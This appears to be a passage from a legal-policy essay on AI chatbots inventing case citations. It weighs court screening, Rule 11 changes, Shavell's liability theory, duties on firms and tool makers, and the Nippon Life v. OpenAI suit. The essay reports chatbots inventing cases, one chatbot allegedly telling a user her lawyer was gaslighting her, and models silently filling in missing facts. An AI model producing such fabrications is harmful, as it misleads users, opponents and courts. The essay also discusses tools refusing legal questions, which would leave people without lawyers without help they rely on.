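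Courts should not let the software reject briefs automatically, because gaps in its database could make it reject briefs that cite only genuine cases. If the database lacked 10% of genuine cases, roughly the gap in CourtListener, and the missing cases were spread evenly, a brief with 20 genuine citations would have an 88% chance of containing at least one that the software could not find (1 − 0.9²⁰). If the database lacked only 0.5% of cases, the chance would fall to about 10%.

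It would be safer to accept the brief and send the filer a list of unmatched citations, with a few days to provide copies or make corrections. The filer would then learn about an invented case before the opponent paid anyone to look for it. The list would go to every filer with an unmatched citation, including people who had never heard of *Mata*.

Checking quotations and holdings automatically is harder, because even good checkers miss some errors and raise false alarms. The computing need not be expensive. In Demir's test, the most accurate text-generating model cost about 66 cents per 1,000 questions about what a court had decided. Requiring a second kind of model to agree before the program accepted an answer halved the number of wrong citations. However, the test used multiple-choice questions. With real briefs, a court would still need a person to review the disagreements.

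Screening could also make people less careful. Lawyers might treat a clean result as the court's approval, and opponents might stop reading the cited cases. Checking that a case exists does not catch a filing that misrepresents it, so the court would have to tell both sides what the program had not examined.

A trial would be simple to design. The court could first run the program for three months without telling filers the results, while staff checked a sample of the unmatched citations by hand. It could then send notices in a randomly chosen half of its cases and compare how many invented citations remained between the two groups when judges read the briefs. The first three months would also let the court estimate the share of all filings that contain an invented case, which trackers cannot provide.

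### Free case law and help for people without lawyers

Both links and screening depend on a database that everyone can use. *How Can AI Augment Access to Justice?* reports that one lawyer who takes on public defence work could not afford a Westlaw subscription and had only the legal database that came free with membership of the Washington state bar. Self-represented litigants do not have even that. If a court required links and accepted no alternative, these people would have to leave out genuine cases that their opponents could cite.

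Canada's law societies fund CanLII, a free case database complete enough that a Canadian court could require links to recent cases without making anyone buy a subscription. But people still have to look up the cases they cite, and Charlotin lists Canadian incidents too, so free access has not eliminated fabrications. The trackers cannot show whether it has made them rarer, because coverage differs so much between countries.

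For the United States, Liu and colleagues recommend wider public access to legal data and guidance on AI for unrepresented filers. Guidance costs little, but it only helps people who see it before they file. The Arizona litigant in *Dineen Shibata v Kotchka* had never read the free advice on the court's website. A warning on the filing page would reach more people, and it would be more useful if it gave one instruction they could follow, such as to cite only decisions they had opened.

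Standard forms can sometimes remove the need to cite cases. According to the Advisory Committee's papers, a Texas task force has produced twelve sets of plain-language forms for disputes between landlords and tenants since 2017. A tenant whose landlord has changed the locks fills in the facts on a request that already cites the relevant part of the Texas Property Code, so the tenant has no reason to ask a chatbot for precedents.

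But forms take time to prepare, suit only routine requests, and can't answer an opponent's legal argument. The task force sent its eviction forms to the Texas Supreme Court in 2018, and they were still awaiting revision in June 2026 after the pandemic and changes in the law. Nobody has measured whether forms reduce fabrications, though they remove one opportunity for them.

### Changing Rule 11

Rodriguez would keep the threat of punishment after filing but make it stronger and more certain. The first of his four changes is guidance on what a reasonable inquiry into AI output involves. At a minimum, lawyers would have to confirm that each authority exists and supports the point, and review any AI-written argument for logic, clarity and merit. They could not delegate this duty to a colleague, a paralegal or a program. Under that rule, William Cranford, who trusted citations that a partner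 had added in *Johnson*, would have had to check them himself. Read strictly, the rule would also make the signer repeat a reliable associate's work on every brief, which could be expensive.

His second change would let judges who act unprompted apply the ordinary test of reasonable conduct instead of looking for bad faith. This would bring federal courts closer to the Florida and Texas rules. It might not lead to many more sanctions, since judges already punished the lawyers in 45 of Rodriguez's 50 cases. But the bad-faith test may have discouraged other judges from going beyond a warning.

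The third change would abolish the 21-day grace period for invented citations. Rodriguez imagines a lawyer who finds fake cases in her opponent's brief. If he withdraws it within the 21 days, she cannot recover the cost of the search, and he has little reason to work differently next time. She could instead expose the fake cases in her own brief, but she would then give up her claim to expenses.

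The grace period is unfair to Hillary, but it also gives Hal a reason to correct the record quickly. As a compromise, prompt withdrawal could protect Hal from a fine but not from paying Hillary's costs.

Rodriguez's fourth change, wider compensation, would let judges order payment of the other side's expenses even when the judges had raised the problem themselves. It seems the most likely of the four changes to increase detection, because opponents would be more confident of being reimbursed for their checking. In a 2005 survey that Rodriguez cites, 55% of federal trial judges thought Rule 11 should compensate as well as deter.

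Jessica Gunder, a law professor whose 2024 article Rodriguez discusses, doubted that Rule 11 could deal with AI fabrications at all. Gunder pointed to the rule's grace period, its procedural obstacles and its exclusion of disputes over evidence-gathering, and predicted that courts would punish only people who lied or ignored obvious facts. Judges have in fact often imposed Rule 11 sanctions for carelessness. But Gunder was right about the exclusion, and because of it the judge in *Johnson* had to rely on the court's inherent power. None of Rodriguez's four changes addresses the exclusion.

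Raymond Brescia, another law professor, expects sanctions to have some deterrent effect but thinks advance rules are needed as well. He favours judges' disclosure orders partly because courts can experiment with them and adapt. But lawyers in Florida faced different duties from one circuit to the next, which is a reason not to leave every court to write its own orders. The argument for links and screening is stronger than the one for disclosure, because they can expose an invented case even when the filer has said nothing about AI. They would also make it easier to decide who deserves a penalty. A filer who corrected a citation after an automatic notice would have done the opponent almost no harm, while one who insisted that the case was real could no longer claim ignorance.

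## Dividing responsibility between users, firms, tool makers and courts

The sanctions described so far fall on the people who wrote, signed or supervised a filing, never on the company whose tool generated the fake case. AI policy outside the courts also often holds each user of a general-purpose tool, rather than the company that released it, responsible for the harm that results from their use.

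A lawyer who files one unchecked brief probably runs only a small risk of a penalty, even though penalties on users should work well in courts. Filers give their names, opponents have a reason to look for mistakes, judges can punish without a separate lawsuit, and anyone can check whether a cited case exists. The threat is likely to be weaker still where nobody opposes the user and there is no public record, such as when an employee puts AI research into an internal report.

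### Shavell's four tests

*Liability for Harm Versus Regulation of Safety* (Shavell 1983, published 1984) compares two ways of controlling dangerous behaviour: liability, which makes people pay after they cause harm, and regulation, which requires them to take set precautions first. The choice depends on who knows more about the risk, whether wrongdoers can pay for the harm, whether they are likely to escape a lawsuit, and what each system costs to run. Sanctions for invented citations work much like liability, while a rule requiring a link for every citation is regulation.

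Liability works better than regulation when the people taking a risk understand it better than a regulator could. A lawyer knows which cited cases nobody has opened, and a firm can find out which tools its staff use. A self-represented litigant may not know that AI invents cases at all. None of them can easily tell how often a particular tool invents cases. The tool maker can measure that with thousands of test questions, but does not know which answers people will file unchecked.

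In a companion paper, *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation* (1983), Shavell considers a risk with two parts. One part depends on each person's circumstances, which only that person knows. The other is the same for everyone, and only the regulator knows it. People who underestimate the shared part take too little care, and weak penalties lead them to take even less. With AI citations, the shared part is the tool's error rate, which the tool maker knows, as the regulator does in Shavell's model.

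The model also combines the tests about paying and escaping. A person decides how much to spend on care, x, by minimising

x + p(x) × q × min(h, y)

where p(x) is the chance of causing harm after spending x, h is the size of the harm, q is the chance of having to answer for it, and y is everything the person owns. The last term matters because nobody can pay more than they have.

Suppose one invented case in ten leads to a fine, a lawyer can pay up to $100,000, and a self-represented litigant can pay $500. The average amount paid per invented case is then at most $10,000 for the lawyer and $50 for the self-represented litigant.

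| Fine | Lawyer | Self-represented litigant |
|---|---|---|
| $500 | $50 | $50 |
| $5,000 | $500 | $50 |
| $50,000 | $5,000 | $50 |

If each invented case did $5,000 of harm, a $50,000 fine would make the lawyer's average cost equal to the harm. *Liability for Accidents* (Shavell, 2008) gives the general rule that when wrongdoers often escape, the penalty should equal the harm divided by the chance of catching them. The rule supports judges who want much larger fines for lawyers, but larger fines would leave the litigant's average cost at $50. Catching twice as many fabrications would at least double that cost. A court can also strike the litigant's argument or dismiss the whole claim, though that may be far out of proportion to the mistake.

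Law firms and the big AI companies can usually pay. The AI companies are the most likely to avoid paying, because they are not parties to the case and do not sign the filings. An opponent who has spent $1,000 exposing a fake case will not sue a technology company over it. Shavell (2008) points out that victims will not sue when a lawsuit costs more than the harm, even if the threat of a lawsuit would have led to a very cheap precaution.

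Penalties may be cheaper to run than rules that cover every filing. Shavell, in *A Fundamental Enforcement Cost Advantage of the Negligence Rule over Regulation*, argues that checking people's conduct only after harm is cheaper than checking everyone's. A rule requiring links to cited cases takes time from every filer, including those who always look up their cases. But each contested sanction needs a hearing and several lawyers. Estimates in Shavell (2008) put the American liability system's administrative costs at a dollar or more for every dollar that reaches a victim. Suing tool makers would be especially expensive because the law is new, whereas a check inside the tool would serve all its users.

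Shavell's companion paper finds that the best policy usually combines liability and regulation. Regulators can then require less precaution than they would without liability, because liability leads people who pose larger risks to do more than the rules require. If people are very unlikely to be held liable for harm, or have very little money, liability doesn't lead them to take more than the required precaution.

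For court filings, this suggests requiring everyone to pass a simple check that the cited cases exist, and using sanctions to make lawyers read the decisions too. Sanctions would add much less for self-represented litigants with no money. The model assumes that nobody can act without taking the required precaution. A filing system that sends back briefs without links to the cited cases comes close to meeting that assumption, but a certificate does not, because people can sign it without checking.

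### What firms and supervisors owe

According to Restrepo and colleagues, the American Bar Association's Model Rules 5.1 and 5.3 already make partners and supervisors responsible for ensuring that junior lawyers and other staff meet professional standards. A supervisor who lets staff use AI without making sure that they understand the risk and check the output may breach this duty. Restrepo and colleagues mention a Massachusetts case in which a senior lawyer tried to blame "interns" for invented citations.

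Clients can also sue for malpractice if an invented case costs them a claim or adds to their expenses. They would have to show that the lawyer's work fell below the expected standard and that this caused the loss. Restrepo and colleagues consider filing unverified AI citations to be evidence of substandard work. A client has more at stake than an opponent who wasted a few hours, but may never learn why the judge rejected an argument.

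Courts have to decide whether a firm is liable for every fabrication (strict liability) or only for those it failed to take reasonable steps to prevent (negligence). Rule 11 is closer to strict liability because it makes firms jointly responsible for their lawyers' violations except in unusual circumstances. The firm in *Mata* shared the penalty under this rule. In *Johnson v. Dunn*, where Rule 11 did not apply, the judge did not sanction the firm Butler Snow because it had taken reasonable precautions.

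Sparing the firm rewards having a policy more than having one that works, even if it seems fair. The firm's policy required people to request permission to use AI, but William Lunsford, who led the group that filed the false citations, had never received a request. Perhaps nobody wanted to use AI, but a firm that expected to pay for every fabrication would have had a reason to find out. It would also have had a reason to limit how much AI-assisted work it took on. Shavell (2008) explains that under negligence, people who take the required care do not pay for the harm they still cause, so they do too much of the risky activity.

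Firm-wide duties are less useful in solo practices, where the careless lawyer is usually also the supervisor. About half of the practices in Pfefferkorn's sample were solo.

### The case for a duty on tool makers

Suppose 100,000 people a year use the same tool to draft a brief with 20 citations. If each spends time worth $150 confirming that the cases exist, together they spend $15 million a year. The tool maker could build that check into the product once. Users would still have to read the decisions, but they would no longer each have to search for cases that don't exist.

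A company could also have the tool withhold a citation it cannot find or show it with a warning. Even large databases have gaps, so a label saying the lookup found no match would be safer than deleting the citation. The label would also give the user more information than a general warning under every answer, like the one the Washington lawyer who used the Lexis assistant admitted ignoring.

Competition may not be enough to make companies improve their tools. Shavell (2008) notes that when customers understand a product's risks, they pay less for dangerous products, which gives manufacturers a reason to improve them even without the threat of liability. But many users do not know how reliable their tool is, and much of the harm from fabrications falls on opponents and judges, who did not choose the tool.

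The best tools have improved anyway, partly because they can search the web. These improvements weaken the case for imposing a detailed legal duty on the leading companies. They also make it harder to excuse a company that sells a legal research tool that doesn't look up its citations.

### The case against

A general-purpose chatbot writes fiction as well as legal briefs, and its maker cannot inspect every court filing. These are good reasons not to make companies guarantee every answer, but weaker reasons not to require a citation check, because a request to draft a motion for a named federal court leaves little doubt about its purpose.

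Tool makers also tell users not to rely on the output. OpenAI has told a court that its users agree not to treat ChatGPT's answers as a substitute for professional advice, according to The Law Reporters' *OpenAI Urges Court to Dismiss Insurer’s Lawsuit Over Alleged AI Legal Advice* (2026). That term may protect the company from claims by a lawyer who should have known better, but it does less to justify the costs to an opponent who never agreed to it.

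The strongest reason to leave the duty with lawyers is that they can easily prevent the harm. They sign the brief, clients pay them for their judgment, and looking up a case takes minutes. If tool makers had to reimburse lawyers' fines, lawyers would have less reason to check. The accident-law rule of contributory negligence can address this by denying compensation to victims who failed to take reasonable care themselves. Under that rule, a lawyer who never opened the cited decisions would recover nothing from the tool maker, but an innocent opponent could still recover losses.

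Fear of lawsuits might also lead companies to refuse legal questions. Lawyers would still have their databases and colleagues, but people without a lawyer would lose the only help many of them can afford. Schwartzstein and Shleifer argue in *An Activity-Generating Theory of Regulation* (2013) that when courts make mistakes, unpredictable lawsuits discourage useful activity. They suggest safety standards that reduce penalties, or sometimes remove liability, for companies that comply. A legislature could give AI companies little or no liability for false case citations they miss if they check every citation against a public database and label the ones that fail.

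A chatbot that refuses to supply unverified citations could still explain a deadline, point a tenant to the right form and suggest search terms for a free database.

Even so, tools may serve unrepresented people worse than the published tests suggest. Lou and Shin argue that most legal tests use questions experts have already tidied up, whereas people without lawyers leave out important facts, bury them in a long story or start from a mistaken idea of the law. In one study they cite, models filled in missing information without saying so 41.1% of the time. In another, training that improved models' reasoning made them 24% worse at declining questions they could not answer. Lou and Shin suggest that unrepresented users could therefore see more fabrications over time. That is possible, but less likely for anyone using the best recent models, which have low fabrication rates. The research still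 gives tool makers a reason to test their products on messy questions from ordinary people.

### Nippon Life v. OpenAI

An insurer's lawsuit against OpenAI is one of the first over whether a tool maker should be held responsible for what a user files. In its complaint of 4 March 2026, Nippon Life (2026) says that Graciela Dela Torre settled a disability claim against the company in January 2024 and agreed not to pursue it further. A year later she wanted to reopen the case, but her lawyer told her she could not. She gave his reply to ChatGPT and asked whether he was gaslighting her, and ChatGPT allegedly said he was. She dismissed her lawyers and, according to Nippon, used ChatGPT to draft a motion to reopen the case.

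The judge refused in February 2025, writing that "her second thoughts are not a valid reason to reopen this lawsuit". Dela Torre then added Nippon to a second lawsuit. The insurer counts 44 motions and similar papers in that case, and 14 requests for the court to accept facts without proof. One of the requests cited "Carr v. Gateway, Inc., 944 F.Supp.2d 602", which does not exist. When someone later asked ChatGPT about Carr, it gave a summary and the same citation.

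Nippon accuses OpenAI of interfering with the settlement contract, helping Dela Torre abuse the legal process, and practising law without a licence. The insurer wants $300,000 in compensation and $10 million in punitive damages, according to Canadian Lawyer's *Nippon Life Insurance Company of America sues OpenAI for practising law*. OpenAI has asked the judge to dismiss the suit. It argues that ChatGPT is not a person and has no legal knowledge or skill, that Dela Torre was entitled to represent herself and use it as a tool, and that it was up to the judge in her own case to assess her arguments.

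*Nippon Life v. OpenAI and the Future of AI Legal Work* (Kalish, 2026) reports that the case was still pending on 9 October 2026. Kalish thinks that a friend without a licence who had given Dela Torre the same help would clearly have broken Illinois law. He also accuses OpenAI of inconsistency, because it praises ChatGPT's help for people without lawyers but describes it as a program that predicts words. The two positions are compatible, since a tool can be useful without understanding or intending anything. But a company that promotes its tool as an aid to people in court should expect them to file what it writes.

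To win its interference claim, Nippon must show that OpenAI knew about the settlement and intentionally caused Dela Torre to break it. Nippon argues that OpenAI monitors chats and is responsible for its tool, much as a manufacturer is for a product. It looks difficult to prove that a company learned of one user's contract through automated monitoring. A product defect claim would not require proof of that knowledge, but Restrepo and colleagues note that courts have no settled rules for such claims about AI legal research. The nearest case they cite is *Nazario v. ByteDance*, in which a New York trial court allowed claims about the design of an algorithm to proceed.

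Even a clear ruling might settle little about invented citations. Nippon sued under an Illinois law written for unlicensed individuals, and Kalish points out that Nippon did not use a 1917 law that bars corporations from providing legal services. If the judge decides that ChatGPT is not a person practising law, another plaintiff could still sue under the 1917 law or bring a product claim.

Nippon's complaint against OpenAI identifies only one invented case, *Carr v. Gateway*, among dozens of filings. A citation check would probably have caught it but left Nippon with nearly all of its legal bills. If Nippon wins, OpenAI's safest response may be to stop ChatGPT from drafting court papers at all, which would harm people without lawyers more than a citation check would.

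According to the complaint, OpenAI's terms did not forbid using ChatGPT to provide tailored legal advice until the company changed them on 29 October 2025. Dela Torre had begun filing nine months earlier. Such a term makes it easier for the company to blame the user, but does not by itself make the program less likely to invent a case.

### What legislators are proposing

New York State Senate's *Senate Bill S7263A* (2025), first introduced in April 2025, would take a more direct approach by imposing liability for damage done by chatbots that impersonate licensed professionals. Perkins Coie's *New York Bill Would Create Private Right of Action Against Chatbot Proprietors* explains that people could sue over substantive advice that only a licensed professional may give, and that telling users they were talking to a machine would be no defence. An opinion article, Bloomberg Government's *New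 York’s Bid to Ban AI Chatbot Legal Advice Has Serious Flaws* (2026), objected that the bill went far beyond impersonation and left courts to guess where information ended and legal practice began.

The same sponsor introduced a new version on 5 August 2026. The New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) would bar companies from knowingly letting a chatbot impersonate a lawyer, and would presume they knew that a chatbot cannot practise law. The attorney general could seek up to $15,000 a day, but the text no longer gives users a right to sue. A company would not be liable if a user deliberately bypassed its safeguards.

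Public enforcement would help with harm that is too small for any one victim to sue over. But the new bill concerns chatbots that pose as lawyers, and most invented citations can arise without that pretence. The bill also exempts developers that only license their technology, so a legal research company that built a product on another firm's model would carry the duty. That is sensible for citation checks, because the research company knows what its customers use the product for and can connect the product to a database.

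Laws on companion chatbots, which people use for conversation and company, take a similar approach to false professional claims. *What 12 State ‘Companion Bot’ Laws Demand of AI Providers* (Tobey, Carr and Atleson, 2026) finds that twelve states have passed such laws and that a ban on misrepresenting licensed services is among the common themes. Existing consumer law may reach further. *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids* (Levy, 2026) reports that eight states sued OpenAI under their consumer protection laws in October 2026, accusing it of harming children and deceiving adults. That suit is not about court filings, but a state could use the same laws against a company that falsely advertised its legal tool as free of hallucinations.

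### People who cannot afford a lawyer or a database

Lou and Shin report that 98% of tenants in New York eviction cases had no lawyer in 2013. A tenant without a lawyer may have a good defence and still file an invented case, because ChatGPT supplied it and only the landlord's lawyer has a Westlaw subscription to check it. A $1,500 fine could be more than a month's rent. If the court dismissed the defence, the tenant could lose their home, even though the invented case may have had no bearing on whether the defence was sound.

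Heavy penalties could also keep people with genuine claims out of court. In Shavell's theory, reducing a risky activity is a benefit when the activity does more harm than good. But people enforce their rights by going to court, and a litigant who hears of the fines may give up a valid claim instead of learning to check citations. Liu and colleagues cite a bankruptcy court's view that people without lawyers stand to gain the most from AI. They also call sanctions "reactive and unevenly applied" and say that sanctions leave the underlying conditions unchanged.

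Leniency can also burden opponents. If Nippon's account is accurate, it had to deal with dozens of pointless filings from one person, and many opponents are individuals or small businesses with less money than an insurer. A court could reasonably disregard an invented citation the first time, explain how to look up a case, and let the litigant correct the filing. If the litigant did it again, the court could impose a fine or restrict future filings. This would protect people who made an honest mistake and give opponents some relief from litigants who would not stop.

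### Invented references in scientific papers

Scientists also sign their work and depend on their reputations, and journals can correct or retract papers with invented references. Even so, Fortune reported that the share of biomedical papers with a fabricated reference rose tenfold between 2023 and early 2026. The audit behind those figures can't show the effect of penalties, because authors' use of AI was growing at the same time and the audit's rate covers the whole field rather than comparing journals before and after they introduced a penalty.

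The audit found about 1.4 fabricated references per affected paper, so a reviewer would usually be looking for one or two fakes in a long list. Reviewers also have less to gain from finding them than opposing lawyers do, and the threat of retraction is weak if nobody checks the references.

A publisher receives every paper before readers do, and most recent papers have a digital identifier that software can look up. An editor can return a manuscript with a list of unmatched references, as a court could with a brief, and can wait weeks for an answer, which a court with an urgent motion cannot. Researchers could also compare journals that start checking on a known date with similar journals that have not started, which would be a better test than the field-wide figures.

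### Where penalties on users should work better

Penalties should have more effect when people misuse AI deliberately and the misuse is easy to detect and prove. Unlike someone who doesn't suspect an error, a person who acts deliberately can weigh the penalty beforehand. If the misuse is also easy to detect and prove, punishment is likely, and even a moderate fine can outweigh the gain.

Some conduct in the court cases comes close. In *Mata*, the court ordered the lawyers to provide copies of decisions that the judge was already looking for, and they submitted text from ChatGPT. A lawyer who cites invented cases again after a court sanction knows the risk, and the new judge can look up the citations in minutes. Lying about the use of AI is also deliberate but harder to prove, as the Fifth Circuit found in *Fletcher*.

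Misrepresenting a real authority is usually harder to penalize than citing an invented one, because the error takes longer to find and may be an honest misreading. If better tools eliminate the most obvious fabrications and leave courts mainly with misrepresented authorities, fines may become somewhat less effective.

Courts can make penalties more effective by automatically notifying lawyers when a citation cannot be matched to a case. A lawyer who ignored the notice would have disregarded a specific warning that the court had on record. A fine for that would be much harder to avoid than today's fines for failing to check.
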